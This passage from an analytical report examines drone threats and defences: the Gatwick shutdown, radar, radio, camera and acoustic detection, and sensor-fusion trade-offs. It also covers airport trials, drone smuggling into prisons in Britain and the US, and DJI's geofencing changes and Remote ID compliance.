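Pasto is harder for the skeptics to explain, because the government controls the city and the people arrested there were allegedly making both drones and explosives. They were also suspected members of the largest dissident faction of the FARC, formerly Colombia's main guerrilla army. Mendoza says such groups have bigger budgets than the authorities. A rich criminal organization can evidently make armed drones without controlling a city the way Islamic State controlled Mosul. This doesn't show that two or three extremists with ordinary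 jobs could do so without the police noticing.

The wartime figures also give some idea of how much harm to expect from a single flight. Most of Islamic State's drone attacks probably killed nobody, and those in Colombia killed about one person for every six attempts. Many of the attacks targeted soldiers and police who had reason to expect them, so unprepared civilians might fare worse, but the armed groups could also try again the next day.

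## The Gatwick shutdown and the problem of detection

In December 2018, Gatwick Airport near London closed its runway for about 33 hours because people kept reporting drones. The incident injured nobody, and no drone hit or dropped anything. But Gatwick's rules require it to close the runway whenever a drone is present, so sightings alone were enough to stop flights at Britain's second busiest airport. People have argued ever since about whether there were any drones and, if so, how many.

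### Thirty-three hours before Christmas

The first report of a drone came at 21:03 on Wednesday 19 December, according to the BBC's *Gatwick drone attack possible inside job, say police*. The airport tried several times to reopen, but each time somebody saw a drone again. The military set up two counter-drone systems on the evening of 20 December, and the first aircraft landed at 05:57 the next morning. Fortune's *London Gatwick Reopens after Mystery Drone Pilot Chaos* (2018) reported that even then the airport warned the drones might not have gone. The closure cancelled or delayed about 1,000 flights and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers.

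Seven police forces contributed to the response. According to a Times report cited in Guernsey Press' *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (2021), a senior officer blamed the trouble on the fact that Sussex Police, the local force, had trained to deal with only one drone at a time.

Armed officers also wrongly arrested a couple, Paul and Elaine Gait, in a raid on their home in nearby Crawley and held them for 36 hours. The Gaits owned no drones and had been at work during the sightings (Giordano, 2020, *Gatwick Airport drone arrest couple to receive £200,000 police payout*). Sussex Police settled their claim for £55,000 in compensation and £145,000 in legal costs, according to The National's *Couple wrongly arrested over Gatwick drones awarded compensation*. Prosecutors have never charged anyone over the flights.

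### How many drones were there?

Sussex Police ended their investigation in September 2019 and concluded that at least two drones had flown. *Gatwick drone inquiry has 'no lines of inquiry' left to pursue* (Thompson, 2019) sets out their evidence. Police had collected 129 reports, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, including a pilot, airport workers and airport police. The reports fell into 12 groups, each lasting between 7 and 45 minutes, and on six occasions witnesses described two drones in the air together. Detectives identified 96 people of interest and ruled them all out. The operation cost £790,000.

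The airport's chief operating officer, Chris Woodroofe, was sure the drones were real. He had worked with many of the witnesses for a decade. He told the BBC that the drone pilot seemed able to see the runway or listen in on the airport's communications, and police called insider involvement a credible line of inquiry.

The doubters point out that nobody has produced a verified photograph. Police recovered a damaged drone near the airport but did not trace it to a pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that on 23 December the detective in charge, Jason Tingley, accepted that people who reported drones after the first alarm might have been mistaken.

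The large number of witnesses is weaker evidence than it seems. Police judged credibility largely by who the witnesses were, but an honest, experienced person can still misjudge a light in the night sky, which gives few clues to its size or distance. After the first report, everyone at the airport was looking for drones, so the later reports were not independent of it. The timing is also odd. The twelve groups of reports, each lasting between 7 and 45 minutes, add up to between two and eight and a half hours, so nobody was reporting a drone for most of the closure. The runway presumably stayed shut because nobody could show that the sky was clear.

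The airport was testing Aeroscope, a detector from the drone maker DJI that reads identification signals from DJI's own products, but it did not settle whether a drone was there. Woodroofe said the culprit had "specifically selected" a drone that Aeroscope could not detect. That would explain why the system didn't help, but so would there being no drone. At least one drone probably flew at some point, and some of the later sightings were probably of something else, but the public evidence cannot establish how many drones there were. More evidence may not come out soon. In *Sussex Police* (2023), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld the force's refusal to confirm or deny that it held information someone had requested about the investigation, and a tribunal dismissed the appeal.

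New Jersey had a similar problem on a larger scale in late 2024, when residents reported mysterious drones night after night. In a joint statement that December, the FBI, DHS, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Pentagon said that more than 5,000 tips had produced about 100 leads. They attributed the sightings to lawful drones flown by companies, hobbyists and police, and to airplanes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones. The Gatwick reports are better evidence because they came mostly from professionals at one site. In both places, though, news of the first sightings led people to watch the sky, where they could mistake ordinary lights for drones.

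### What each sensor picks up, and what defeats it in a city

**Radar** sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. The signal spreads out on its way to the drone and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. At twice the distance, only a sixteenth of it remains. Small drones also reflect little of the signal. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists long range and good performance in darkness and bad weather as radar's strengths. Radar has difficulty with small, slow drones near the ground, where unwanted echoes, called clutter, can mask the drone's echo.

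Radars usually separate moving objects from the background by the slight change in frequency that motion causes in the echo. A hovering drone hardly moves, so a filter that removes stationary echoes may also remove the drone. If the operator loosens the filter, the screen fills with birds, which are about the same size and speed as small drones. Buildings add more echoes and hide whatever is behind them.

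**Radio-frequency receivers** detect a drone's control link without transmitting anything themselves. Most compare the signals they detect with a library of known drone signals. Several receivers working together can also locate the transmitter from the angle at which its signal reaches each of them or from tiny differences in arrival time. If the transmitter is the pilot's controller, this may reveal where the pilot is. In a city, drone signals are hard to pick out because other radio traffic fills the same frequencies and many drones hop from one frequency to another.

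Tao and colleagues describe a way to improve this at fixed sites. Engineers record the site's normal radio noise and mix it into the software's training examples, so that the software is trained to work despite it. The method doesn't help against drones controlled through fiber-optic cable or flying a preset route.

**Cameras** can show what an object is and sometimes what it is carrying, but a distant drone occupies very little of the picture. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a video collection in which the average drone fills 0.02% of the frame. In a high-definition image, that is a patch about 20 pixels on a side, and at that size a drone and a gull can look much the same. Drones also turn suddenly, which changes their apparent shape and can make a tracking system lose them.

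Thermal imagers detect heat, so they work at night, but their images show less detail and contrast than an ordinary camera's do in daylight. Warm buildings behind a drone can hide it. Neither kind of camera can see through a wall, and fog or heavy rain shortens the range of both.

**Microphones** pick up the pattern of tones that spinning rotors make. They are cheap, transmit nothing, and are good for distinguishing drones from birds, which have no motors. But they work only at short range, and traffic or a cheering crowd can cover the sound. Drones in a group are also hard to tell apart by sound.

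### Fewer missed drones or fewer false alarms

Since these sensors fail for different reasons, most designers combine them, an approach called sensor fusion. Tao and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing it. Software can merge the raw data, which keeps the most information but also the most noise. It can extract distinguishing features from each sensor's data, such as a drone's shape and the rhythm of its radio pulses, and classify those together. Or it can classify each sensor's data separately and then combine the results.

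Combining verdicts is the easiest method to analyze. Suppose an airport's sensors record 10,000 flying objects in a month, nearly all of them birds and ordinary aircraft, and that 125 are drones. The second number is a real one. During a preliminary test at Oslo airport in July 2021, Norwegian police detected 32 unauthorized drones making 125 flights inside the no-fly zone, according to INTERPOL (2022). Assume also that:

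- Each sensor flags 90% of drones.
- Each sensor wrongly flags 5% of everything else.
- The sensors make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Drones detected, of 125 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 113 | 494 | 19% |
| Any one of three sensors | 125 | 1,408 | 8% |
| At least two of three | 122 | 72 | 63% |
| All three | 91 | 1 | 99% |

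A single sensor correctly classifies about 95% of the objects it examines, yet four out of five of its alarms are false because the base rate of drones is low, meaning that few of the objects in the sky are drones. A 5% error rate on the 9,875 objects that are not drones produces far more alarms than the 125 drones can.

Raising the alarm whenever any of the three sensors reacts catches practically every drone but causes almost three times as many false alarms as a single sensor. Waiting for all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 34 drones. Requiring two of the three to agree produces fewer missed drones and fewer false alarms than a single sensor, which is the main argument for sensor fusion. Defenders have made both kinds of mistake since Gatwick, missing a drone at Leipzig airport and mistaking a balloon for a drone near El Paso.

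Even 72 false alarms a month would be hard for an airport to tolerate. If each one closed the runway for half an hour, the closures would total 36 hours, slightly more than the Gatwick shutdown in 2018. Sites where drones are rarer would have a higher ratio of false alarms to real ones. With one drone a month among the 10,000 objects, the two-of-three rule would still give 72 false alarms, and guards who had answered dozens of them might be slow to respond to the real one.

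Assuming that the sensors are independent is optimistic, because one tall building can block both the radar and the camera. If one of the three sensors is a radio receiver and the drone transmits nothing, the other two must both react, and the chance of detection under the two-of-three rule falls from 97% to 81%. Under the rule that all three must react, the system would never detect that drone.

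### What the airport trials found

The Oslo test in July 2021 prepared for a larger one. In September, INTERPOL, the international police organization, and the Norwegian police tried 17 counter-drone systems at the airport over three days, during which more than 2,000 aircraft took off and landed. They ran 61 tests of radio receivers, radars, multi-sensor systems and jammers, with police pilots flying the drones. Afterwards they compared each drone's flight log with a recording of what the operator had seen on screen.

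The organizers awarded points but did not name a winner. A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone, 50 for locating it to within 100 meters, and 25 for locating the pilot. They deducted three points for each false alarm, so 17 false alarms would cancel out one detection. This penalty seems lenient for a test meant to help officials decide whether to close an airport, especially as the organizers suggested that a false alarm could be comparable to the threat from a real drone.

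INTERPOL found that the systems were more likely to detect drones from the most popular manufacturers, because every radio-based system had those signals in its library. All the drones in the exercise were common, unmodified models, and the suppliers' own trained employees operated the equipment, whereas police or security staff would do so at a real airport. These conditions would tend to make the equipment perform better than it would in ordinary use. The suppliers had nine hours to set up, which was not enough for some, and the organizers blamed this mainly on "a large amount of unjustified optimism." INTERPOL also warned that most testing elsewhere takes place on open ground, so a system that does well there may perform poorly among glass-fronted buildings.

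The FAA ran a much bigger program at five American airports from February 2022 to September 2023 (FAA, *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*). *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) reports that the agency made 14,772 flights with 42 drones to evaluate 21 detection technologies and nine mitigation technologies. The program was completed by 62% of the detection technologies and 33% of the mitigation technologies. Radio-frequency problems and poor performance were the main reasons for failure.

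These percentages are shares of products, not of drones detected, so a technology that completed the program may still have missed many flights. Lyons and Patterson give no detection rates. The results suggest that buyers shouldn't rely on vendors' claims, since more than a third of the detection technologies that vendors thought ready for an airport did not complete the program.

The FAA reported much better results from a two-week trial than the short-range radar achieved in the DHS trials. The agency flew more than 100 commercial and home-built drones and said in a video about the trial that the equipment detected and identified all of them, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. The two results could both be correct, because the FAA used several types of equipment, and a drone counts as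 detected even if only one of them picks it up late. A perfect detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a system that sounded the alarm constantly would have a perfect rate too.

Gatwick spent £5 million on new equipment in the days after the shutdown. Woodroofe said in 2019 that the airport flew a drone every day to test the equipment, and that the equipment detected it. This is a sensible way to check for broken sensors, but a poor guide to how well the equipment would detect an unfamiliar drone that nobody was expecting.

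Official standards for detection equipment have been slow to arrive. In 2024 the FAA planned to issue minimum performance standards in 2025 and continue research through 2028. In March 2026 it told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that research on the effects of detection and mitigation systems was still under way. In July 2026 FAA staff observed a week of counter-drone tests that the Transportation Security Administration led at a Florida air base, according to Chen's *TSA cUAS Testing Support*.

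### Machine learning and mobile phone masts

Much recent research trains software to recognize drones in footage from ordinary cameras. Researchers have compared the methods that Ding and colleagues survey mainly on stored collections of images and video. Some of these collections are quite realistic, such as thermal recordings of two or three tiny drones flying in front of buildings and trees. Others are artificial, including one of 140,038 images generated with a video game engine. Testing on either kind does not involve monitoring a real skyline for months and investigating each alarm.

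Drones make up about 29% of the labeled objects in one collection that Ding and colleagues describe, and the rest are birds, helicopters and airplanes. In the airport example above, drones made up only 1.25%, so software that does well on the collection could still produce mostly false alarms at the airport.

Another line of research, called integrated sensing and communication, would use mobile phone networks as radar. Phone masts already transmit radio signals, and a drone reflects some of them even if it transmits nothing itself. Because the masts, power supply and licensed frequencies already exist, a country could monitor much more of its low airspace without building a separate radar for every district.

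*Multi-Sensor Integrated Sensing and Communication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Thomä, Sommerkorn and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing three or more small receivers around a site. Each receiver picks up the mast's signal directly and, a moment later, its reflection from the drone. The delay shows how much farther the reflected signal traveled, which places the drone somewhere on an ellipse with the mast and the receiver as its foci. The ellipses from the receivers cross at the drone's position.

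Putting the receivers near the site also strengthens the echo. If a drone is 800 meters from the mast, a receiver 200 meters from the drone gets an echo 16 times as strong as an identical receiver at the mast would. Thomä and colleagues assume a smaller antenna for the receivers near the site, so the echo would be only about four times as strong.

They tested the idea only in simulation, using the layout of a real solar farm near Bad Salzungen in Germany, about 500 meters across. They calculated signal strength assuming free space with no clutter, which is a reasonable start for a rural solar farm but omits clutter, the main difficulty in a city.

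Tao and colleagues show that China has gone further, with 5G equipment of this kind installed at Baoshan Airport in Yunnan and along a sea crossing at Zhoushan in Zhejiang. But before an airport used such equipment to decide when to close a runway, it would need to know how many drones the equipment misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

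## Drone deliveries into prisons

Unlike at Gatwick, where nobody could prove that a drone had been there, prison staff often have the drone itself, sometimes with the cargo still attached. Smugglers have been flying contraband into prisons for about a decade, and because they do it for money, they try again when a delivery fails. Prisons therefore offer the longest record of how well peacetime domestic defenses work against people who keep trying.

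### How much of the rise is real

Staff recorded 1,497 drone incidents at prisons in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, about four a day, according to the Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026). That was 13% fewer than the 1,712 recorded the previous year. The earlier total was up 43% on the year before it, as Unmanned Airspace reported in *UK Prison Services records 43 per cent annual increase in drone incidents*.

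Officials disagree about what such a jump means. The National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) treats drone sightings as one sign that the drug problem is getting worse. In *Prisons* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, a justice minister, Richards, cautioned against reading a rise in reports as a rise in flights, because staff may be reporting more carefully. If so, the latest fall in reports may not mean fewer flights either.

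In the British figures, an incident counts only if a member of staff saw the drone, and several drones seen together count as one incident. In the United States, staff at the Fort Dix federal prison intercepted a drone delivery of a 46-pound laundry bag full of contraband, according to Corrections1. That delivery would count as one incident in the British figures, as would the delivery of a single phone. An increase of about 14% in the average load would therefore offset all of last year's fall in incidents.

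There is also little sign that fewer drugs got into prisons. The Ministry of Justice reports that drug finds rose 1% to 26,630, the highest number in the series, while finds of mobile phones fell 2%. Finds depend on how hard staff search, and prisons carried out too few random drug tests to reliably estimate how many prisoners use drugs.

In US federal prisons, better recording probably explains much of the early rise in drone incidents. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's 2020 *Audit of the Department of Justice's Efforts* found that the Bureau of Prisons began tracking drones only in 2018, when it logged 23 incidents, followed by 57 in 2019. Fox News reported 479 incidents in 2024 and linked the increase to advances in detection. The first year of record-keeping is a poor baseline, so the roughly twentyfold increase since 2018 almost certainly overstates the real growth.

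Georgia has firmer evidence because its prison department also counts the drones it captures. It recovered 31 in 2020, 45 in 2021 and 72 in 2022. More searching will turn up more drones, but each recovery confirms that a drone was there. Georgia's monthly incidents also rose from 17 in January 2025 to 63 that September, according to WSB-TV, which seems too fast for changes in reporting habits alone to explain.

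### A delivery business

Prisoners order goods on smuggled mobile phones. Partners outside buy and pack the goods, and a pilot flies them in by drone. Georgia's corrections commissioner, Oliver, writes in *Operation Skyhawk Takes Aim at Drones* that pilots there earned between $6,000 and $10,000 a drop. At that price, a pilot can treat a lost drone as a business expense. The drones also bring in phones, which prisoners can use to order more goods, so one successful delivery makes later ones easier.

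The inspector general's audit describes a drone recovered at a federal prison with a package containing 20 phones, 23 vials of injectable drugs, dozens of syringes and several packs of tobacco. Some of these items are cheap and legal outside, so the profit in smuggling them comes from the prison's ban.

In June 2026, officials announced the prosecution of 12 people, some of them prisoners, accused of using six drones to make at least 38 drops of contraband into ten federal prisons (ABC News, *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons*, 2026). Officials called it the largest federal prosecution of its kind so far. Almost all the defendants came from Macon, Georgia, or had ties to it, though the prisons were spread from Louisiana to West Virginia (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The defendants allegedly stored drugs, phones, tobacco and saw blades in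 a former daycare center.

According to Corrections1, the indictment covers September 2023 to May 2026. If the allegations are true, the group averaged slightly more than one drop a month and used each drone for about six drops. At Georgia's rates, its pilots would have earned between $228,000 and $380,000. A crew that travels this far can also avoid a well-defended prison and deliver to another, which makes it hard to judge a defense by the results at a single site.

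### Operation Skyhawk

Georgia's best-known investigation started with one captured drone. Officials downloaded its location history, and "all of the prisons basically lit up," an agent told ABC News (2025). The state prison department and an FBI gang task force then analyzed phone records, watched suspects and tapped calls.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the wiretaps allowed local police to prevent a murder that a prisoner had arranged and to stop more than 170 drops between November 2023 and March 2024. That is at least 34 drops a month, whereas staff had reported 284 sightings in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 24 a month. The comparison is loose because police may have stopped some drops before the drones took off, but it suggests that staff were seeing only some of the drone traffic.

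On 28 March 2024, Georgia Governor Brian Kemp announced 150 arrests and more than 1,000 criminal charges. Investigators had seized 87 drones, 273 phones from inside prisons, 185 pounds of tobacco and 51 pounds of ecstasy, among other things, and put the total street value above $7 million. The Governor's Office said the operation was "effectively shutting down" a multistate criminal enterprise.

The newspaper examined the case and found less than that in public view. At first, officials named only a handful of the people they had arrested, including the owner of a drone repair shop, who denied any part in smuggling, and an employee. The most detailed warrants concerned prison staff. While listening for drone deliveries, investigators had heard conversations suggesting that at least six officers were helping one prisoner move drugs and money. One warrant accused an officer of acting as lookout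 for an expected drone. Officials insisted that most of those arrested were prisoners and civilians. Even if a prison stopped every drone, staff could still bring in contraband.

The Georgia Recorder's *Contraband is entering Georgia prisons from the sky as drone drops rise* reports that a department official told state lawmakers the arrests had reduced deliveries, and that incidents had fallen to 15 in December 2024. The timing supports this only in part. In October 2024, seven months after Kemp's announcement, there were 39 incidents, more than the monthly average before the investigation. The count reached its low two months later but was above 30 again by June 2025. In November it was either 63, the figure lawmakers heard, or 71, which ABC News reports as a record.

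Oliver says the money draws people back. "They go to jail, get out, and do it again," he told the Journal-Constitution. In October 2026 officers broke up another attempted delivery to a Georgia state prison and arrested one person. WSB-TV's *Suspects accused of trying to smuggle contraband inside Georgia prison* (2026) reported that the suspects had rented a motel room to pack the contraband.

### Nets, windows and no-fly zones

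A smuggler has to get the package to the prisoner as well as over the wall, so prison staff still have a chance to intercept it after the drone has left. Intercepting the package works just as well when the drone has no radio link.

Which defenses work depends largely on where the packages land. Oliver told lawmakers that most in Georgia land on roofs, and that prisoners climb through service spaces in the ageing buildings to fetch them. A net over the exercise yard would not stop these deliveries, but repairs inside the building might.

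In England, the weak point is often the cell window. In July 2025, the chief inspector of prisons reported regular drone deliveries to two high-security prisons, Manchester and Long Lartin in Worcestershire, and called them a threat to national security. The two prisons hold some of the country's most dangerous men, including terrorists. At Manchester, inspectors had found prisoners burning holes in supposedly secure windows to take in packages. A year later, HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025-26* still described the flow of drugs into prisons as "a grave threat to stability."

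The prison service was slow to make repairs. The Independent's *New report says prisons are too slow to respond* cites the audit office's finding that the service spent only £67 million of the £97 million set aside for security between 2022 and 2025, while its maintenance backlog doubled. The government then put more than £40 million into physical security at 34 prisons in 2025–26, including exterior netting and reinforced windows, according to a later answer to Parliament, *Prisons* (Richards, 2026). The Ministry of Justice's *New measures to tackle prison drones, drugs and boost employment* (2026) mentions another £35 million, announced in June 2026, for work that includes heavy-duty window grilles.

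Drone incidents fell by 13% in the same year as the £40 million program. The work may have helped, or staff may have reported a smaller share of incidents. The ministry warns against crediting any single measure, and a national total cannot show whether flights moved from the 34 prisons to the others. Comparing the two groups before and after the work would be a much better test.

No-fly zones look like a weaker defense. Since January 2024, flying a drone within 400 meters of a closed prison in England and Wales has been an offense. In the first full reporting year afterward, incidents rose 43%. The zones may have encouraged staff to report more incidents, and they give police grounds to act before a drone drops anything. But someone carrying drugs to a prisoner already risks a long sentence, so a further penalty for the flight seems unlikely to deter them. Enforcement is also limited. "We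 don't police the airspace," a Greater Manchester detective said in The Independent's *Prisons unable to keep up with crisis of drones delivering drugs*.

### Finding the pilot, and blocking the signal

When staff in Georgia spot a drone, they call the local police, who look for suspicious people or vehicles nearby and send a dog team if there is a trail to follow in the woods. Detection equipment can shorten the search. Unmanned Airspace reports that South Carolina combines 50-foot nets with a system that can locate the pilot.

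Such equipment has not ended the problem in Georgia or South Carolina. The Journal-Constitution found that Georgia spent millions of dollars on detection systems and that drone operators devised ways to defeat them. South Carolina's recorded incursions rose from 69 in 2019 to 262 in 2022, though better detection would raise the count even if the number of flights stayed the same. The state's corrections director, Joel Anderson, says that drones now fly farther and faster and carry up to 35 pounds. Nearly half of the department's posts are vacant, according to Corrections1, so a prison that locates a pilot may have nobody to send.

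Police catch pilots when they plan for it. Two operations around English prisons in 2025 led to nine arrests. Courts can also impose long sentences. DroneDJ's *Drone smuggling scheme ends in 81-year prison sentence* describes a Florida man who organized repeated drops into state prisons. Such a sentence is unlikely to deter other pilots while the fee stays at several thousand dollars, and Georgia's figures after Skyhawk suggest that replacements arrive within a year.

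Electronic barriers are designed to block a drone's radio signals near the prison. Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, tried one at its prison. A good result there would be weak evidence that barriers would work on the mainland, because a single small island prison attracts few smugglers, who have no other prison there to target. Spider's Web's *Drony zrzucały telefony za więzienne mury. Służby postawiły tarczę* (2026) reports that Greece is now expanding the anti-drone systems at its prisons with equipment from its military. The law is an obstacle in Britain, where using a jammer is generally a criminal offense (Ryan, *Beyond 2019*, 2026).

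American prisons may also be able to stop deliveries from being ordered. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission allowed state and local prisons to jam mobile phones if they first test for interference with their neighbors, according to *FCC Approves Cellphone Jamming in State and Local Prisons* (Bosch, 2026). Jamming could help because the Macon group and the Skyhawk suspects allegedly relied on phones inside prisons to arrange their drops, but the policy is too new to have results.

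### Repeat smugglers and one-time attackers

A defense can make smuggling unprofitable and still be far too weak against an attacker. If a pilot earns $6,000 for each successful delivery and loses a $3,000 drone on each failed one, the pilot breaks even when one flight in three succeeds. A prison that stops two-thirds of flights therefore removes the profit, even before counting the risk of arrest. An attacker facing the same defense would have a one in three chance of getting a single drone through, and about a 70% chance of getting at least one through in three independent attempts.

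Investigators also lose their main advantage when someone plans a single flight, because that person leaves a much shorter trail than a smuggling group does. Skyhawk grew out of a drone that had already flown to many prisons and phones that the suspects had used for months. The Macon group had allegedly been flying for more than two and a half years before prosecutors unsealed the charges.

In other ways, a lone attacker is usually worse off than smugglers, who get practice, an income that replaces lost equipment, and customers inside who can tell them when to fly and collect whatever lands. The smugglers' 46-pound load is more worrying, because analysts have taken comfort from the small payloads of commercial drones.

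Nearly all of this record comes from places where staff could watch a drone but could not legally stop it. Oliver complained that even if one flew within reach, "I can't touch it." The SAFER SKIES Act has since allowed American prison officers to stop drones, and they can qualify through a shorter course than police take, according to the Congressional Research Service. Prisons will probably provide the first evidence of whether interception works, because few other sites in a country at peace have enough hostile flights to measure its effect.

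## Safeguards built into drones and ground robots

Nets, radars and police patrols help only once someone is flying a drone, but manufacturers can build in safeguards before selling it. Geofencing stops a drone from entering forbidden areas, and Remote ID broadcasts the positions of the drone and its pilot. Because these safeguards are part of the drone, they provide some protection even in districts where a city can't afford sensors. However, the person they are meant to restrain owns the drone and may be able to disable them.

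### DJI's switch from blocks to warnings

DJI, the Chinese company with about 70% of the world's consumer drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. Its software stopped pilots from flying near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings unless they got an unlocking license from the company. DJI has since turned these no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones," where the app shows an alert but the pilot can still fly (DJI, 2025).

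| Start of the change | Where |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | The United States (from 13 January) and the rest of the EU |
| November 2025 | All remaining countries (from 17 November) |

Agricultural drones were to follow from December 2025, and DJI planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

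DJI mainly argues that pilots are responsible for where they fly. It points out that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and chose other tools, such as Remote ID. It also says the blocks interfered with lawful work. An American pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport but still have to wait for DJI staff to review a separate application, a delay that was worst for rescue teams. The blocked areas around airports also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's maps.

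Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy," according to The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing*. He said substantial evidence showed that the old system had made flying safer, especially among pilots who did not know the rules, and recalled the DJI drone that crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists nuclear power plants and wildfires among the places where DJI no longer blocks flights.

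DJI replies that the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk," but that is weak reassurance unless somebody was counting incidents. The Day After AI also reports that compulsory no-fly zones remained around British airports, an exception that DJI's account leaves out. If that is right, the European experience is weak evidence about the sites people worry about most. The blocks ended in Belgium five months before they ended in Estonia, so a researcher could run a much better test by comparing reports of drones near airports in the two countries over those months.

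Geofencing has done little to stop determined people. Islamic State's drone attacks continued after DJI blocked flights over much of Iraq and Syria in 2017, and Paterson and Khalil note that users can disable or bypass such restrictions. Geofencing also works poorly for temporary closures. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, point out that manufacturers typically load restricted areas onto a drone in advance, while police also close airspace at short notice for a crowd or a visiting politician. They found that ordinary drones lack the hardware and software to enforce these temporary zones.

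Geofencing stopped only careless operators. Its loss matters to defenders mainly because restricted airspace may now contain more harmless drones, which guards have to sort through to find a dangerous one.

Sources disagree on whether the law already requires geofencing. Paterson and Khalil write that European, British, American and Japanese rules all require it. But the US rule requires drones to broadcast a signal and doesn't require them to block flights. The EU police agency Europol also found no standard geofencing requirements to keep drones out of restricted areas, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*. Some of the confusion probably comes from the term "geo-awareness," which EU rules use for a function that warns the pilot.

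### What Remote ID broadcasts, and to whom

Remote ID broadcasts more information than the license plate it is often compared to. In the United States, a drone must broadcast a unique identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the time at least once a second. If the equipment is built in, the broadcast also includes the position of the pilot's controller and any emergency status. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the takeoff point instead.

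A drone's Remote ID signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick it up. Only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, and it passes the name to police and security agencies on request.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities, used receivers near airports in Indiana and Florida to pick up drone broadcasts. The company that supplied the receivers estimates their range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. At the town range, about ten receivers in the honeycomb pattern from the earlier city example would cover 780 square kilometers, compared with 75 of the sensors that reach only 2 km, so a city could afford to monitor its whole area for drones that broadcast.

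The broadcasts also show police where to look for the pilot. ASSURE traced drone activity near a federal prison and a county jail in Terre Haute, Indiana, to a starting point at a fast-food restaurant. But most flights last less than 35 minutes, which leaves officers little time to reach the pilot. There is also no record of a broadcast unless a receiver picks it up.

The United States has no national network of receivers. The FAA proposed that drones also report over the internet, then dropped the idea after public opposition and technical difficulties. The agency expected industry to develop a network version voluntarily, but representatives of a commercial drone group told GAO that companies were generally unwilling, partly because of signal interference.

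### How many drones comply

The rule took effect in September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because modules were scarce. Just before enforcement began, SkySafe's *Five of the Seven Drone Manufacturers Tested* (2024) reported that most of the manufacturers it had tested would miss the deadline. SkySafe sells drone-tracking data, so it has an interest in the subject, and seven manufacturers is a small sample.

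According to ASSURE, half of the 415,095 drones registered for commercial and other non-recreational flying had Remote ID equipment on record by April 2025, as did 31% of the 456,169 recreational registrations. The combined share was about 40%, consistent with the drone industry association's statement, quoted by Mobility Engineering Technology, that compliance was below half. A lawyer at Rupprecht Law checked one class of registrations for DJI and three other makers and found that about 62% appeared not to comply. The lawyer chose the four makers from memory, so that figure does not apply to drones in general.

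These figures are all shares of products or registrations, not flights. New drones usually have the equipment built in and probably fly more often than older ones, so more than 40% of flights may broadcast. But the count excludes unregistered drones.

### The careless 99.5 percent

Micheal Torphy, an assistant section chief at the FBI, told police chiefs in May 2026 that Remote ID would catch only the "careless and clueless," but that they make up "about 99.5 percent of people that we encounter" (SmarterArticles, *AI Drones and Police Warnings*, 2026). Consistent with this, officers seized about 700 drones during the World Cup that summer, and there were no reports that anyone had armed any of them.

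Torphy's estimate may be somewhat high, because agents most easily encounter careless pilots who broadcast their position. It also describes what pilots intend, not how many of them broadcast. Someone planning a crime can use an older drone, build one, or disable the signal, leaving police no Remote ID broadcast to follow.

It can still help indirectly. Paterson and Khalil argue that if nearly all lawful drones identified themselves, guards could treat an unidentified drone near a sensitive site as potentially hostile. How well this works depends on how many careless pilots comply. New York police counted about 23,000 illicit drone flights a month in the summer of 2025, according to *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), an account by the police research group PERF of a meeting it held. Suppose that 0.5% of those flights, or 115, were malicious and never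 broadcast.

| Careless flights that broadcast | Silent flights a month | Malicious share of silent flights |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13,846 | 1 in 120 |
| 90% | 2,404 | 1 in 21 |
| 99% | 344 | 1 in 3 |

The figure of 115 is illustrative and would include smugglers and voyeurs as well as any attackers. But the table shows why compliance among harmless people matters. At today's rate, a silent drone is almost certainly harmless, and police cannot chase 460 of them a day. At 99% compliance, they would have a manageable 11 or so a day. Reaching that rate depends on routine measures such as checking registrations and fining hobbyists.

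### Banning a manufacturer, and filtering 3D printers

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission added DJI to its covered list of equipment it considers a national security risk. Paterson and Khalil say this will ban sales of the company's new products in the United States. The listing addresses worries about a Chinese supplier, not misuse by customers, and Americans can still use the DJI drones they already own. Police and rescue services that rely on DJI will have to find replacements.

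Drones may also become harder to detect if American buyers spread out over many smaller brands or build their own. INTERPOL found in its airport trial that detection systems work best against popular makes. With more variety, suppliers' signal libraries would cover less of what is flying.

Paterson and Khalil would rather make safety features a condition of sale for every manufacturer. Governments would test each model themselves and stop non-compliant ones at customs. Paterson and Khalil also want the large markets to adopt common standards, because otherwise manufacturers will design for the most lenient country and sell everywhere else online. These rules could work well for ready-made consumer drones but would do less about aircraft that people assemble from parts.

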